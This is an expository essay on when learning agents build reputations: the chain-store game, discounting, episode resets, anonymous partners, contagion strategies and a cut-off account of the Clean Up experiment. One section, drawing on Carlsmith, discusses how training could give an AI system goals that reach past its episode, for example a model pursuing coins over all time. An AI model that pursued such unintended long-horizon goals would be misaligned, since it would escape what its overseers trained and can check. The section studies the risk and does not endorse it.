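# How episode resets, persistent identities and cross-episode objectives affect whether learning agents build reputations

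## What reputation-building is and when it pays

Reputation-building means accepting a loss now so that others will act differently later. A shop that refunds a doubtful complaint loses the price of the goods but may keep the customers who hear about it. A firm that sells below cost to hurt a new rival loses money on every sale but may scare off the next rival. Economists worked out much of the theory for firms in the late 1970s and early 1980s. The question of when reputation-building is worthwhile now also arises for computer programs that learn by trial and error alongside other agents. The answer depends heavily on how designers set up the training: which future gains count, whether the other agents can recognise the program when they meet it again, and whether they act on what they know.

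*Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1982) defines a player's reputation as the beliefs that other players hold about its unknown characteristics and use to predict its behaviour. *Reputations in Repeated Games* (Mailath and Samuelson, 2013) gives the example of people who distrust a watch offered by a stranger on a subway platform but trust a special deal on a watch from an established jeweller. Buyers can check the jeweller's past dealings, and selling a bad watch would hurt the jeweller's future business. For trained programs, "belief" can mean only that a partner's behaviour varies with what the agent did before.

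Reciprocity within a single encounter differs from reputation-building, although the two can look the same from outside. If two agents play ten rounds of a game and never meet again, each can still reward and punish the other during the game. They might use tit-for-tat, cooperating first and then copying the partner's last move. Cooperation can benefit an agent under those conditions even if nobody remembers the game afterwards. In reputation-building, the benefit comes in a later encounter, with a new partner who has learned of the agent's earlier conduct or an old one who remembers it. Anastassacos, García and colleagues (2021), in *Cooperation and Reputation Dynamics with Reinforcement Learning*, make a similar distinction between direct reciprocity, where the same agents meet repeatedly, and reputation mechanisms, which let an agent choose its action based on the standing of a partner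 it may never have met. Cooperation within one long encounter is therefore not enough to show that agents are building reputations.

### Reinforcement learning in brief

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns to act from numerical rewards. At each step, the agent observes the state of its environment, takes an action and receives a reward, which may be negative. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) defines the agent's policy as the rule that maps states to actions. Training changes the policy so that the agent collects more reward over time.

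"Over time" needs a precise meaning, and the return supplies it. The return is the sum of the rewards from some moment onwards, usually with later rewards counting for less:

G = r₀ + γ·r₁ + γ²·r₂ + γ³·r₃ + …

Here r₀ is the reward for the current action, r₁ the reward one step later, and so on. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, multiplies each reward once for every step it is delayed. In an example from Murphy's overview, *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), γ is 0.99, so a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 today if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 if it arrives after 17. An agent with γ = 0 cares only about its immediate reward and is called myopic. An agent that discounts by γ also behaves as if the interaction had a 1−γ chance of ending after each step, which is 1 in 100 when γ = 0.99.

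Agents usually train in episodes. An episode is one run of a task from a starting state to an end, after which the environment resets. Sutton and Barto's *Reinforcement Learning* gives plays of a game and trips through a maze as examples. In the standard formulation, set out in *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025), one episode does not affect the dynamics of the next. But the agent's policy does carry over, which is how it improves by playing the same game thousands of times.

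The experiment of Anastassacos and colleagues shows these parts in a simple form. Ten agents played 10,000 episodes, each consisting of 200 random pairings. In every pairing, both agents played a prisoner's dilemma in which each could cooperate, giving up 1 so that its partner received a larger benefit, or defect, keeping the 1 and giving nothing. Each agent kept a table of estimated values for cooperating and for defecting, given its partner's current reputation label (good or bad). Nine times in ten it took the action with the higher estimate, and otherwise it picked at random so that it kept trying both actions. The learning rule then moved the estimate for the chosen action slightly towards the reward received plus γ, set to 0.99, times the best estimate for the situation that followed. A later benefit can raise the estimate for cooperating above the estimate for defecting only through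 the γ term.

### The chain-store game

The standard example of a costly act that might pay off later is a game that Reinhard Selten introduced in 1978 in *The Chain Store Paradox*. A chain store has a branch in each of 20 towns. In each town one local competitor decides, in turn, whether to open a rival shop. If it does, the store must either accommodate it and share the market peacefully or fight it with a price war. Everyone sees every decision. Selten warned that the story is a device for exposition and that nobody should take it for a model of a real situation. The payoffs in each town are these:

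| What happens in the town | Store's payoff | Entrant's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| The entrant stays out | 5 | 1 |
| The entrant comes in and the store accommodates | 2 | 2 |
| The entrant comes in and the store fights | 0 | 0 |

Once a competitor has entered a town, the store earns 2 there by sharing the market and 0 by fighting. The store is tempted to fight because doing so may keep competitors out of other towns. In *The Chain-Store Paradox Revisited*, Trockel (1986) considers a case with 20 towns in which the first seven competitors enter and the store fights them all. If the next nine stay out, the store earns 5 in each of those towns, or 45 in total, with four towns still to go. Sharing in all 20 towns would have earned it only 40.

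Selten's own analysis counts against this plan when everyone knows which town is last. That problem is part of the question of where an episode ends, so for simplicity we assume for now that there is no known last town.

### The investment condition

An entrant has just opened a shop, and the store is considering a fight. Fighting costs it 2, the difference between the 2 it could have had and the 0 it will get. Each later entrant that stays out because of the fight brings the store 5 where it would otherwise have had 2, a gain of 3. Let γ now discount from one encounter to the next, and let q be the chance that a later entrant both knows of the fight and stays out because of it. The next encounter then adds an expected gain of 3·q·γ, the one after it 3·q·γ², and so on without end. This series sums to 3·q·γ/(1−γ), and the fight pays when

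2 < 3·q·γ/(1−γ).

Solving for γ gives γ > 2/(2 + 3q). If every later entrant knows and stays out, so that q = 1, the threshold is γ > 0.4. If γ is read as the chance of continuing, a store with γ = 0.4 can expect 0.4/0.6, or two thirds, of a further encounter. At 3 per encounter, that is worth exactly the 2 that the store loses by fighting. Milgrom and Roberts analyze the game with an endless line of entrants in an appendix, and their general condition also gives 0.4 with these payoffs.

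When fewer entrants know or care about the fight, the store must be more patient for fighting to be worthwhile. The threshold for γ rises to about 0.57 if half of them stay out because of the fight, and to about 0.87 if one in ten does. For an agent with γ = 0.99 from one encounter to the next, the fight would be worthwhile even if fewer than one entrant in a hundred responded to it.

That last figure looks too good, and it is. The derivation makes several simplifying assumptions:

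- The encounters never run out, and the payoffs stay the same in all of them.
- Without the fight, every later entrant would come in.
- One fight is enough, and its effect neither fades nor grows, so that q is the same for every later entrant.
- The store can accommodate the entrants that come in anyway without weakening its reputation among the rest.

The final assumption matters most. In Milgrom and Roberts's main model, some entrants have such poor alternatives that they enter even when they are certain of a price war. The store must then fight again, giving up 2 each time, or show the others that it sometimes shares. If it keeps fighting, each later encounter brings 5 with probability q and 0 otherwise, whereas sharing would bring a steady 2. With the chain-store payoffs, fighting is worthwhile only if q·γ > 0.4, which is a much stricter condition. A store that deters two entrants in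 five or fewer can never recover what it gives up by fighting, however patient it is, whereas under the simpler condition enough patience makes fighting worthwhile for any q above zero. Which condition fits a given case depends on how forgiving the audience is of a lapse.

The γ in the investment condition applies per encounter, but programmers set γ per step, and an encounter may last many steps. If 100 steps separate one encounter from the next, a γ of 0.99 per step becomes 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37, per encounter. This is below 0.4, so an agent that seems very patient would have no reason to fight even if its audience saw everything. In the experiment with ten agents, each round was both a step and an encounter, so γ was also 0.99 per encounter.

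### What has to be in place

The formula yields three requirements. First, later encounters must count in the objective, the quantity that training increases. If the return stops at the end of the current encounter, the γ between encounters is effectively zero, and so is the whole right-hand side. Second, partners must be able to link the conduct to the agent, either because they saw it themselves or because they can consult a record. Third, partners must respond to what they know. If an entrant knows all about the last price war and opens its shop anyway, its knowledge doesn't help the store.

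q is the chance that a partner knows what the agent did (linking) multiplied by the chance that a partner who knows acts on it (responding). If half the entrants hear of the fight and half of those stay away, q is only a quarter, and the threshold for γ rises to about 0.73. An experimenter who finds no reputation-building will want to know which factor was missing, because the remedies differ, and a better record won't help if partners ignore it.

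Partners need not respond to a reputation. The endless game of Milgrom and Roberts has an equilibrium (a set of strategies in which no player gains by changing only its own strategy) where entrants stay out as long as the store has never shared a market. It has another where every entrant comes in whatever the store has done, and the store never fights. In the second equilibrium q is zero, so the store gains nothing by fighting. The value of q therefore depends on what the partners currently do, and the payoffs alone don't determine it.

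Doubt about the store's character gives entrants a reason to watch what it does. Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, suppose that entrants think there is a small chance that the store enjoys fighting. A store that does not enjoy it can then profit from acting as if it did, and Kreps and Wilson call the cost of the early fights a "worthwhile investment". The doubt can be tiny. Milgrom and Roberts calculate a case in which staying out is worth at least three quarters of what an entrant would gain from a peacefully shared market. If entrants think there is about a one-in-a-thousand chance that the store always fights, a store that does always fight will face at most four entries, however many markets there are. At one in a million, the limit is nine.

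Learning programs may respond to a partner's record simply because they expect past behaviour to continue. Milgrom and Roberts remark that a store would also fight entrants if it thought they formed expectations this way. A program that learns its policy from experience comes close to forecasting like this, provided that a partner's record sometimes predicted something useful during training. Early in training, when all the agents still act more or less at random, a record predicts very little.

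Even when the condition holds and building a reputation would increase a learner's total reward, the learner may not discover this. It has to try the action that lowers its immediate reward, meet partners who already respond to that action, and trace the later gain back to the earlier sacrifice despite the noise in between.

### Reputations for cooperation and for toughness

The investment condition applies to kind acts as well as hostile ones. Kreps and Wilson begin by observing that players may want to look "tough" or "benevolent". A standard example of the benevolent case, which Mailath and Samuelson use throughout their survey, is a firm that chooses between high and low effort while each customer chooses between a customised product and a standard one. High effort always costs the firm 1, and customers want the customised product only if they expect high effort. The firm's profit is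 2 from a customer who buys the customised product and gets high effort, and 1 from a customer who buys the standard product and gets low effort. If one period of high effort convinced all later customers, the firm would give up 1 now and gain 1 in every later period, so the investment would be worthwhile for γ above 0.5.

The firm has to supply high effort to every customer for as long as it wants to be known for it, while the store fights one price war and, if it succeeds, has nobody left to fight. Milgrom and Roberts argue that, for firms in general, a credible threat deters all but the toughest entrants, so the firm rarely has to carry it out. A successful reputation for toughness can therefore produce very little visible toughness, which makes it much harder to detect by counting actions than a successful reputation for cooperation, which shows up in nearly every encounter.

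Most experiments with learning agents measure cooperation. Anastassacos and colleagues, for example, measured it as the population's average reward over the second half of training, scaled by the benefit of a cooperative act. Their agents could build a good reputation by helping others. They could also refuse to help, but they could not give up some of their own reward to make a partner worse off than a refusal would.

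## What an episode reset removes from the objective

An agent benefits from a reputation only if later encounters count in its objective and its partners know what it did and act on it. The usual way of training agents together interferes with both conditions because it divides their experience into episodes and starts each one afresh. The size of this effect depends on what the reset clears and how many encounters occur between resets.

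### One pass through the training loop

Khan, Willi and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games*, train agents against naive learners. A naive learner improves its own return and ignores the fact that its co-players, the other agents in the game, are learning too. It goes through a loop much like this one, which is typical of multi-agent training:

1. The program draws partners from a pool. A partner from an earlier episode could in principle treat the agent according to what happened then. A new partner could do so only with the help of a record.
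2. The program resets the environment, putting every object, score and resource back to its starting value. Traces of earlier conduct, such as a rival's boarded-up shop or a noticeboard listing past price wars, disappear. A record survives only if the programmer keeps it somewhere that the reset does not touch.
3. The program clears the agents' working memory. Many agents use a recurrent neural network, which passes a set of numbers called the hidden state from each step to the next as a running summary of what the agent has observed. Setting these numbers to zero deletes a partner's summary of how the agent treated it.
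4. The agents play. Their hidden states fill up again, and they can respond to anything that has happened since the reset. Reputations can form here, but they last only until the next reset.
5. The program computes the return by adding up the discounted rewards from the first step of the episode to the last. Rewards from later episodes stay out of the sum, whatever caused them.
6. The program updates the weights, the adjustable numbers in the network that determine its policy. The new weights go into the next episode, so whatever a partner has learned from the agent's conduct does survive.

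Khan and colleagues use "history" for what an agent remembers from the current episode and "context" for what it remembers from earlier ones. An agent can play tit-for-tat with history alone, but to respond to what a partner did before the reset, it needs context or a record. The usual training loop provides neither.

In the investment condition, q is the chance that a later partner knows of an act and responds to it. Clearing the environment and the hidden states pushes q towards zero, and cutting off the return sets the γ between episodes to zero. Either is enough to make an act that lowers immediate reward a bad investment. If a programmer keeps a perfect public record across episodes but still cuts off the return at the end of each one, partners may respond to past conduct, but the agent's objective doesn't include the rewards from their responses. If the return extends across episodes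 but no trace of past conduct remains, later rewards will be the same whatever the agent did.

### One encounter per episode, or many

If the chain-store game resets after every town, the store's return is 0 for fighting and 2 for sharing, with no profits from later towns included. If all 20 towns fall within one episode, the return includes those later profits, so a reputation built by fighting early can increase it. Anastassacos and colleagues likewise put 200 pairings in each episode, so an agent that helped early on could make up the lost reward before the reset. Their results therefore concern reputations within an episode and don't show that a reputation can benefit an agent across a reset.

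A finite episode still limits when fighting is worthwhile. Suppose that m encounters remain after the current one, that a fraction q of later entrants respond, and that the store does not discount. A fight lowers the store's payoff by 2 now and raises its later payoff by 3·q·m, so fighting in the last encounter is always a net loss. If every later entrant responds, one remaining encounter is enough to make up the loss. If half of them respond it takes two, and if one in ten responds it takes seven.

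Discounting can remove the incentive even from a very long episode. With γ = 0.99 per step, encounters 100 steps apart already fall just short of the 0.4 threshold. At 200 steps apart, the next encounter has a weight of only 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 0.13. With that weight, an endless series of deterred entrants would be worth only about 0.46 to the store, against the 2 that it loses by fighting. For the weight to stay above 0.4, encounters must be under about 92 steps apart. The gap has to be shorter still when fewer entrants respond:

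| Later entrants that the fight keeps out | Weight that the next encounter needs | Longest gap with γ = 0.99 | Longest gap with γ = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.40 | 91 steps | 915 steps |
| Half | 0.57 | 55 steps | 559 steps |
| One in ten | 0.87 | 13 steps | 139 steps |

An experimenter who puts 50 encounters into each episode and sees no agents build reputations should check the number of steps between encounters before concluding that the partners are the cause.

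### When everyone knows which encounter is last

So far we have treated q as given. If everyone knows how many towns there are, it is no longer obvious that any entrant should respond to a fight.

When the store faces the entrant in town 20, it has nobody left to deter, so it will share, and the entrant comes in. The entrant in town 19 can work this out. A fight in town 19 can't change what happens in town 20, so the store has no reason to fight there either, and this entrant comes in too. The same reasoning applies to town 18 and so on back to the first town, so the store shares 20 times and earns 40. Game theorists call this way of solving a game from its end backward induction.

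A store that deterred everyone from the first 17 towns and shared the last three would earn 91. Selten accepted the logic of the induction but thought well-informed players would not follow it, and he called this conflict the chain-store paradox.

Milgrom and Roberts trace the result to common knowledge. Everyone knows that sharing is the store's best reply to entry, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. An entrant will therefore expect the store to share, even after watching it fight every previous entrant.

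In 1982, Milgrom and Roberts and, independently, Kreps and Wilson removed this certainty by adding a slight doubt about the store's character. In Kreps and Wilson's version, entrants think the store might be a type that enjoys fighting. Such a store always fights, so sharing a single market proves that the store is ordinary, and every later entrant comes in. An ordinary store therefore has a lot to lose by sharing early.

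With Selten's payoffs, an entrant that faces even odds of a price war expects to earn 1 by entering, the same as by staying out. In Kreps and Wilson's solution, an entrant with n towns to go, including its own, stays out if p, the probability it assigns to the incumbent being a type that always fights, is above (1/2)ⁿ. This threshold is 1/2 in the last town, 1/4 in the one before, and less than one in a thousand when ten towns remain. An initial probability of one in a thousand is therefore enough to keep entrants out of the first ten of Selten's 20 towns.

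Kreps and Wilson also work through the end of the game when entrants start with a one in ten estimate that the store is the type that always fights. Everyone stays out until three towns are left. The next entrant then comes in because keeping it out would take an estimate of at least 1/8. By their formula, an ordinary store fights at this point with a probability of one third. If it shares the market, it loses its reputation and the last two entrants come in. If it fights, entrants raise their estimate to one in four, which leaves the next entrant indifferent between entering and staying out. The store has to randomise because, if an ordinary store always fought at this point, a fight would not distinguish it from the other type and the next entrant would come in anyway.

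Reputation can deter entry even when every entrant knows the store is ordinary, as long as each is unsure whether the others know, a point Kreps and Wilson credit to Milgrom. Patience still matters. In Kreps and Wilson's finite game, an ordinary store with Selten's payoffs shares the market at the first entry if γ from one town to the next is below 0.4, the same threshold as in the endless game.

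Learning agents do not normally reason backwards from the last town, but trial and error could lead them to the same behaviour. A store that can tell which encounter is last will learn that it gains nothing by fighting there, and entrants that can tell will learn that it is safe to come in. The encounter before it then becomes the last one in which a fight could matter. The unravelling would spread backwards slowly, one encounter at a time, and training might end before it got far.

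A population of learners could also create the doubt that Kreps and Wilson rely on, if its members differ in lasting ways. For example, some stores might fight more than others because they started with different weights, and entrants would then benefit from paying attention to a store's past. Random exploratory moves don't have this effect, because a store that fights at random in one town is no more likely than any other to fight in the next.

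### Clocks, time limits and random endings

A learner's inputs determine whether it can tell that the end is near. Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017), in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate this with a two-state task. The agent starts in state A, where it can stay put for no reward or jump to state B for a reward of 1. It can't leave B, and each further step there gives a reward of −1. The best plan is to wait and jump at the last moment, which the agent can learn only if it sees the remaining time. Without that information, it does best never to jump. In a social game, the equivalent of a last-moment jump would be cheating a partner that has no time left to retaliate.

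A simulated one-legged robot showed the same effect. When Pardo and colleagues gave it the remaining time as an input, it learned to throw itself forward just before the time limit, which gained it some distance and ended the episode before it would have fallen.

To an agent without a clock, the time limit looks like a random event that can happen at any step. Programmers can also make the ending truly random, for example by stopping the episode with a fixed probability after each encounter. Backward induction then fails because there is no known last encounter to start from. If the game continues with probability 0.9 after each encounter, and encounters are 50 steps apart with γ = 0.99 per step, the next encounter has a weight of 0.9 × 0.99⁵⁰, or about 0.54. The investment condition then holds for a fully responsive audience, although there can still be an equilibrium in which entrants ignore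 the store's record.

Hiding the clock from agents is a poor substitute for ending episodes at random. Pardo and colleagues placed agents on a small grid with a goal worth 50 points in one corner and a goal worth 20 in another. Agents lost a point for each move, and the episode stopped after three steps. When both goals were out of reach, agents that could see the time stayed where they were, while agents without a clock moved toward the nearest goal anyway and lost points. A store trained without a clock might likewise go on fighting in the last town, where it has nothing to gain, and an observer could easily mistake this for a commitment to its reputation.

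The effect of a time limit also depends on how the algorithm estimates future reward. Many algorithms don't wait for the complete return. Like the learning rule in the experiment with ten agents, they move v(s), their estimate of the return from a state s, towards a target built from the reward r and the next state s′:

r + γ·v(s′).

Learning from one's own estimate in this way is called bootstrapping. When a task has really ended, no more reward can come, so the target is r alone.

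Pardo and colleagues argue that if a time limit is part of the task, as in a match of fixed length, the program should treat it as a true ending and show the agent how much time is left. If the limit is only there to give the agent varied experience, the program should keep using r + γ·v(s′) at the cut-off, which they call partial-episode bootstrapping. With this method, the robot learned from 200-step episodes to hop for at least a million steps.

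Whether a program treats a cut-off as an ending affects reputations near the cut-off. Suppose a program stops the chain-store game after 20 towns only to save time, and the state includes a list of the store's past responses. If the program treats the cut-off as an ending, the target in town 20 is 0 for fighting and 2 for sharing. With partial-episode bootstrapping, each target also includes the discounted value of the next state, in which the list includes the store's response in town 20. If the store has learned in earlier towns that entrants avoid a store that has never shared, fighting can have the higher target in town 20, even though the program will reset before another entrant arrives.

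This correction extends the agent's horizon past the cut-off but not into the next episode. Pardo and colleagues ensure that the agent never experiences a step from the last state of one episode to the first state of the next. They add the value of a hypothetical continuation with the same list and the same kind of partners. Even if a program joined the two episodes by mistake, the store would have no reason to fight after a complete reset, because a fresh starting state is worth the same whatever the store did before.

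### What the partners' weights retain

The most thorough reset of the environment and the hidden states still leaves the weights alone, and an agent's conduct affects its partners' weights. Khan and colleagues write the naive learner's update in roughly this form:

new weights = old weights + α × gradient of its own return.

The gradient is the direction in which a small change to the learner's weights raises its return fastest, and the learning rate, α, sets the size of the change. After this update, an entrant that has just lost money in a price war is slightly less likely to enter. If the same network plays the entrant again in the next episode, the store has a slightly better chance of earning 5 instead of 2. The price war has therefore deterred an entrant across a reset, even though there is no public record of it and the entrant has no working memory of it.

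The store's own update doesn't account for the benefit of deterrence in the next episode. Like the entrant's, it is an ordinary policy gradient. It uses only ∂J/∂w, which measures how the store's return J in the current episode would change if its weights w were slightly different and everyone else's, including the entrant's weights u, stayed the same. The benefit of deterrence comes from the effect of w on u′, the entrant's weights after its update, multiplied by the effect of u′ on J in the next episode. Some meta-learning methods include this product by optimising through the co-players' learning.

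The extra reward appears in the store's return for the next episode, so the update doesn't credit it to the decision to fight. If the entrant stays out in that next episode, the store makes no decision in that town, and the update has no action to reinforce.

An example from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith makes the same point with a game in which the agent always has a choice. Each day, an agent can take 1 unit of reward or give 10 units to the next day's agent. If the previous day's agent gave, today's agent gets 10 for giving and 11 for taking. Otherwise, it gets 0 for giving and 1 for taking. Taking brings 1 more in both cases, so an update that compares actions within a day favours taking, even though agents that always gave would get ten times as much as agents that always took.

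Naive learners do badly even at reciprocity. Khan and colleagues note that in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where agents can reward and punish each other directly, naive best responses end in unconditional mutual defection. A reputation stored only in a partner's weights would be even harder to learn, because one update changes the partner's policy very little, so it might take many fights to deter the partner noticeably.

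### The programmer's episode and the incentivized episode

Carlsmith, who examines whether training could produce AI systems that pursue long-term goals, warns against assuming that a reset in an agent's code removes its incentive to affect later episodes. He distinguishes two meanings of "episode". The intuitive episode is a natural-looking unit, such as a game of chess or a chatbot's conversation with a user, at the end of which the programmer gives reward. The incentivized episode is the span of time over which training actually pressures the model to optimise. It covers only the consequences of an action that can causally influence the updates to the model. If training runs from January to July, the incentivized episode can't last longer than six months, because nothing that happens after July can affect an update. Within that limit, its length depends on the details of the training process.

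The period over which training gives an agent an incentive to plan may be much shorter than the episode in the code. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, a reward 1,000 steps away has a weight of about 0.00004, so an agent starting a 10,000-step episode has almost no incentive to pursue rewards near the end. The period may also be longer than the episode. For example, someone might treat each token (a word or part of a word) that a language model predicts as a separate episode, but Carlsmith points out that the usual training also rewards computation at one token that helps predict later ones.

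The incentive can survive a reset in several ways. The reset may leave files, user accounts or records in place, or the program may let later rewards influence the update for an earlier action. The learning rule can also be responsible. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) found that Q-learning, which keeps running estimates of each action's value, sometimes learned to sacrifice present reward for later reward even with γ set to 0. An outer loop that selects among learners may also reward them for how they do in later episodes.

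The incentivized episode doesn't determine how an agent will behave, either. Carlsmith imagines a model that is rewarded during training for collecting gold coins within ten minutes. The model might learn to pursue coins over all time, since that goal could earn just as much reward in those ten minutes. It would then care about what happens after the tenth minute, even though no training update had depended on that.

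Critics of the concept object that "direct" pressure is too narrow a test. A programmer might immediately reward a store for conduct that looks likely to build a good reputation. The store could then learn to protect its reputation even though its return never included any later profit. Carlsmith acknowledges such cases but reserves the term for consequences that have happened before the update. The objection is reasonable when the aim is to predict whether agents will build reputations, because rewarding reputable conduct can produce it whether the reward comes from later customers or is based on a supervisor's forecast.

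Carlsmith recommends examining the training process closely, then running experiments. A suitable experiment would train one group of agents where giving up reward in one episode increases reward in the next, and a second group where it has no effect on the next episode. If the first group gives up reward more often, training is rewarding something beyond the reset.

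## Anonymous partners and persistent identities

Even when the return includes later encounters, an agent can build a reputation only if its partners can recognise it. Selten's entrants always can, but recognition is often harder in training, where agents meet partners at random and a partner may see only its own games or be unable to tell one agent from another.

### What recognition adds

Suppose a store has 20 potential entrants. Each encounter brings one of them at random, and each remembers only its own dealings with the store. After a fight, the next entrant has a 1 in 20 chance of being the one that lost money in it. If that entrant always stays out from then on, q is 1/20, and the investment condition becomes

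γ > 2/(2 + 3/20) ≈ 0.93,

compared with 0.4 when everyone sees the fight. The store now has to expect more than 13 further encounters, rather than two thirds of one, to recover the 2 that it gave up. With γ = 0.99 per step, encounters can be at most 7 steps apart, down from 91.

The threshold rises with the number of entrants, N. It is 2N/(2N + 3), which is 0.77 for five entrants and 0.985 for a hundred. Private memory does help the store in one way. If the store shares a market with one entrant, the others don't find out, so its reputation suffers only with that entrant.

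In this example, each entrant still recognises the store. If ten stores look identical and only one of them fights, an entrant faces a price war one time in ten. With Selten's payoffs, it stays out only if the chance of a war is above one half, so it keeps entering, and the store that fights loses 2 each time without deterring entry. If six of the ten stores fought, entrants would stay out of all ten markets, including those of the four stores that never fight. Without recognition, a store shares the benefit of its fights with every store that looks like it, and its own fights may be too few to change what entrants expect.

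### A patient player whose record everyone can see

At the opposite extreme, *Reputation and Equilibrium Selection in Games with a Patient Player* (Fudenberg and Levine, 1989) studies a long-lived player who faces a sequence of opponents, each of whom plays only once but has observed all previous play. The opponents also think there is some chance, however small, that the long-lived player always takes the action it would most like to be known for.

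Under these conditions, the long-lived player's payoff in any equilibrium exceeds a bound, and the bound approaches its Stackelberg payoff as its discount factor approaches 1. The Stackelberg payoff is what a player could earn by publicly committing itself to one action and letting opponents respond in their own interest. Manea, in *Reputation*, a set of lecture slides, defines it as

u* = max over actions a of [min over opponents' best replies to a of u(a, reply)].

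In the chain-store game this is 5, the payoff of a store that has committed itself to fighting and so keeps every entrant out.

Such a bound can be calculated using Bayes' rule. Entrants come in only if they think a fight is no more likely than not, so each fight at least doubles their estimate of the probability that the store is the type that always fights. Starting from one in a thousand, nine doublings take this estimate above one half, so a store that always fights faces at most nine entries. An ordinary store that copies this behaviour earns, at worst, 0 in the first nine encounters and 5 in each one after that, which is equivalent to a steady 5·γ⁹ per encounter. For γ = 0.99 this is 4.57. For γ = 0.9 it is only 1.94, slightly less than the store would earn by always sharing, so an impatient store gets no useful guarantee.

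If the store is patient, the bound rules out the equilibrium in which every entrant enters regardless of what the store has done. But the bound assumes that opponents read the whole record and respond to it sensibly, and learning agents may do neither.

Fudenberg and Levine prove the result for games in which both sides move at the same time. They note that it needs changing for other games, where different strategies can look the same to an observer. In the chain-store game, for example, nobody can see what the store would have done to an entrant that stayed out. This doesn't hurt the store, which already earns 5 when entrants stay out. But a restaurant that nobody visits can't show that its food is good.

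The bound also does not determine how often the store will fight. According to Li and Pei (2021), a small subsidy for entering makes an incumbent that is building a reputation fight more aggressively, while a large one removes its reason to fight. With Selten's payoffs, a subsidy of more than 1 would lead an entrant to come in even if it were certain of a price war, so the store's record could not deter it.

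### Cooperation among strangers

Agents can have a reason to behave well even if nobody recognises them. *Social Norms and Community Enforcement* (Kandori, 1992) gives an example of a community that sustains cooperation even though each member knows only its own experience.

*Lecture 16* (Pei, 2023), a set of notes on this literature, describes the model. In each period, an even number of players form random pairs and play a prisoner's dilemma without learning whom they have met. Two cooperators get 1 each, and two defectors get 0. A defector who meets a cooperator gets 1 + g, and the cooperator loses l. Everyone follows a contagion strategy, cooperating until a defection occurs in one of their own matches and then defecting forever, so a single defection eventually spreads to everyone. Camera and Gioffré (2014) point out in *A Tractable Analysis of Contagious Equilibria* that the number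 of defectors can at most double in each period, and that a defector can exploit each cooperator only once, because the victim becomes a defector too.

With four players and g = 1, cheating a cooperator brings 2. After the first defection there are two defectors. In the next period they meet each other with probability 1/3, and defection does not spread. Otherwise each meets one of the two remaining cooperators, and from then on all four defect. The first defector therefore exploits an expected discounted total of 1 + 2γ/(3 − γ) cooperators and gets 2 from each. Cooperating forever is worth 1/(1 − γ), which is more than defecting brings if γ is above about 0.69. For two players who always meet each other, the threshold is 0.5.

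Defection takes longer to spread through a larger population, so the original defector can go unpunished for longer. With 20 players, defection needs at least five periods to reach everyone. Even at that speed, γ would have to be at least 0.82 for cooperation to be worthwhile, and at least 0.89 with 120 players. This minimum rises slowly with population size because the number of defectors can grow exponentially.

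Getting victims to defect in turn is harder than deterring the first defection. In a population of 20, a player who has just seen the first defection knows that its next partner will be a cooperator with probability 18/19. Defecting gains it g now but creates another defector, while cooperating slows the contagion and loses l only if it meets the first defector, a 1 in 19 chance. The threat therefore works only if l is large, and Pei notes that the required l becomes implausibly large as the population grows. A single defection also ends cooperation permanently.

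Ellison (1994), in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Anonymous Random Matching*, deals with both problems by adding amnesties. At the end of each period everyone sees the same random number, and if it is high enough, everyone goes back to cooperating. Amnesties make the punishment milder, so players gain less from slowing the contagion. Ellison sets the chance of an amnesty so that a player is indifferent between cooperating and being the first to defect. A player who has already seen a defection then prefers to defect, because one more defector matters less when others are already defecting. Sufficiently patient players can sustain cooperation this way for any g and l.

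Ellison also shows that the players can do without the public random number by treating the periods as several separate games played in rotation. If γ is 0.99 and there are ten games, the first takes place in periods 1, 11, 21 and so on, and its effective discount factor is 0.99¹⁰, or about 0.90. A lower discount factor softens the punishment, just as an amnesty does. However, the players all have to keep count of the periods and agree on the number of games.

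These strategies ask a lot of agents that learn by trial and error:

- **Few mistakes.** The agents of Anastassacos and colleagues picked an action at random one time in ten. If 20 agents did this while otherwise cooperating, at least one would defect by accident in 64% of rounds. Ellison's version with amnesties can cope with mistakes if they are rare and independent. It has more trouble with members who always defect, because a player who believes there are many of them may see no point in cooperating after an amnesty.
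- **Memory.** An agent has to remember that it has seen a defection. If a reset clears its hidden state, the reset acts as an amnesty, so contagion can deter a defection only through what happens in the rest of the episode.
- **A shared strategy.** The threat depends on nearly everyone passing a defection on, and an agent that learns to do so among agents that don't has little effect on what others earn by cheating.

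Whether simple contagion works also depends on the type of game. It fails in Pei's version of a market with sellers and buyers, because a buyer cheated by one seller gains nothing by refusing to trust the next. Deb and González-Díaz found an equilibrium for such games in 2019, but it includes a long phase in which sellers make little effort and buyers trust them anyway. Learners seem unlikely to find this equilibrium by chance.

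Contagion also doesn't give any agent a reputation of its own. Partners react to what has happened to them and know nothing about the player they are facing, so they treat a player who has cooperated a thousand times the same as one who has always defected. Defecting hurts the defector only because it makes the whole population less cooperative. An experimenter could distinguish contagion from reputation by taking partners that others have cheated and introducing an agent with a visible record of always cooperating. If the partners were following a contagion strategy, they would defect against this agent despite its record.

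Recognition makes cooperation much easier to arrange. Kandori also showed that a community can achieve any mutually beneficial outcome if each agent carries a label, such as a reputation, membership or licence, and the community updates the labels systematically.

### The Clean Up experiment

*A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of reputation and cooperation in human groups* (McKee, Hughes and colleagues, 2021) tested the effect of making individual contributions visible. The researchers, most of them at the AI company DeepMind, ran parallel experiments with trained agents and people.

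Both played Clean Up, a five-player video game on a 23-by-16 grid. Players earn a point for each apple they collect in an orchard. Pollution builds up in a separate river, and the dirtier the river, the more slowly the apples grow back. A player who cleans the river helps everyone but collects no apples in the meantime. Players can also give up points to fine one another. An agent gave up 1 point to take 50 from another.

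McKee and colleagues trained 120 agents for each condition, drawing five of them at random for each 1,000-step episode. Each agent had its own network and trained for 100 million steps, or 100,000 episodes, with a discount factor of γ = 0.99 per step.

The agents did not play for points alone. The program added an intrinsic reward, meaning one that comes from the agent's design instead of the game:

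r = rₑ + rᵢ

rᵢ = −a·max(c̄ − c, 0) − b·max(c − c̄, 0)

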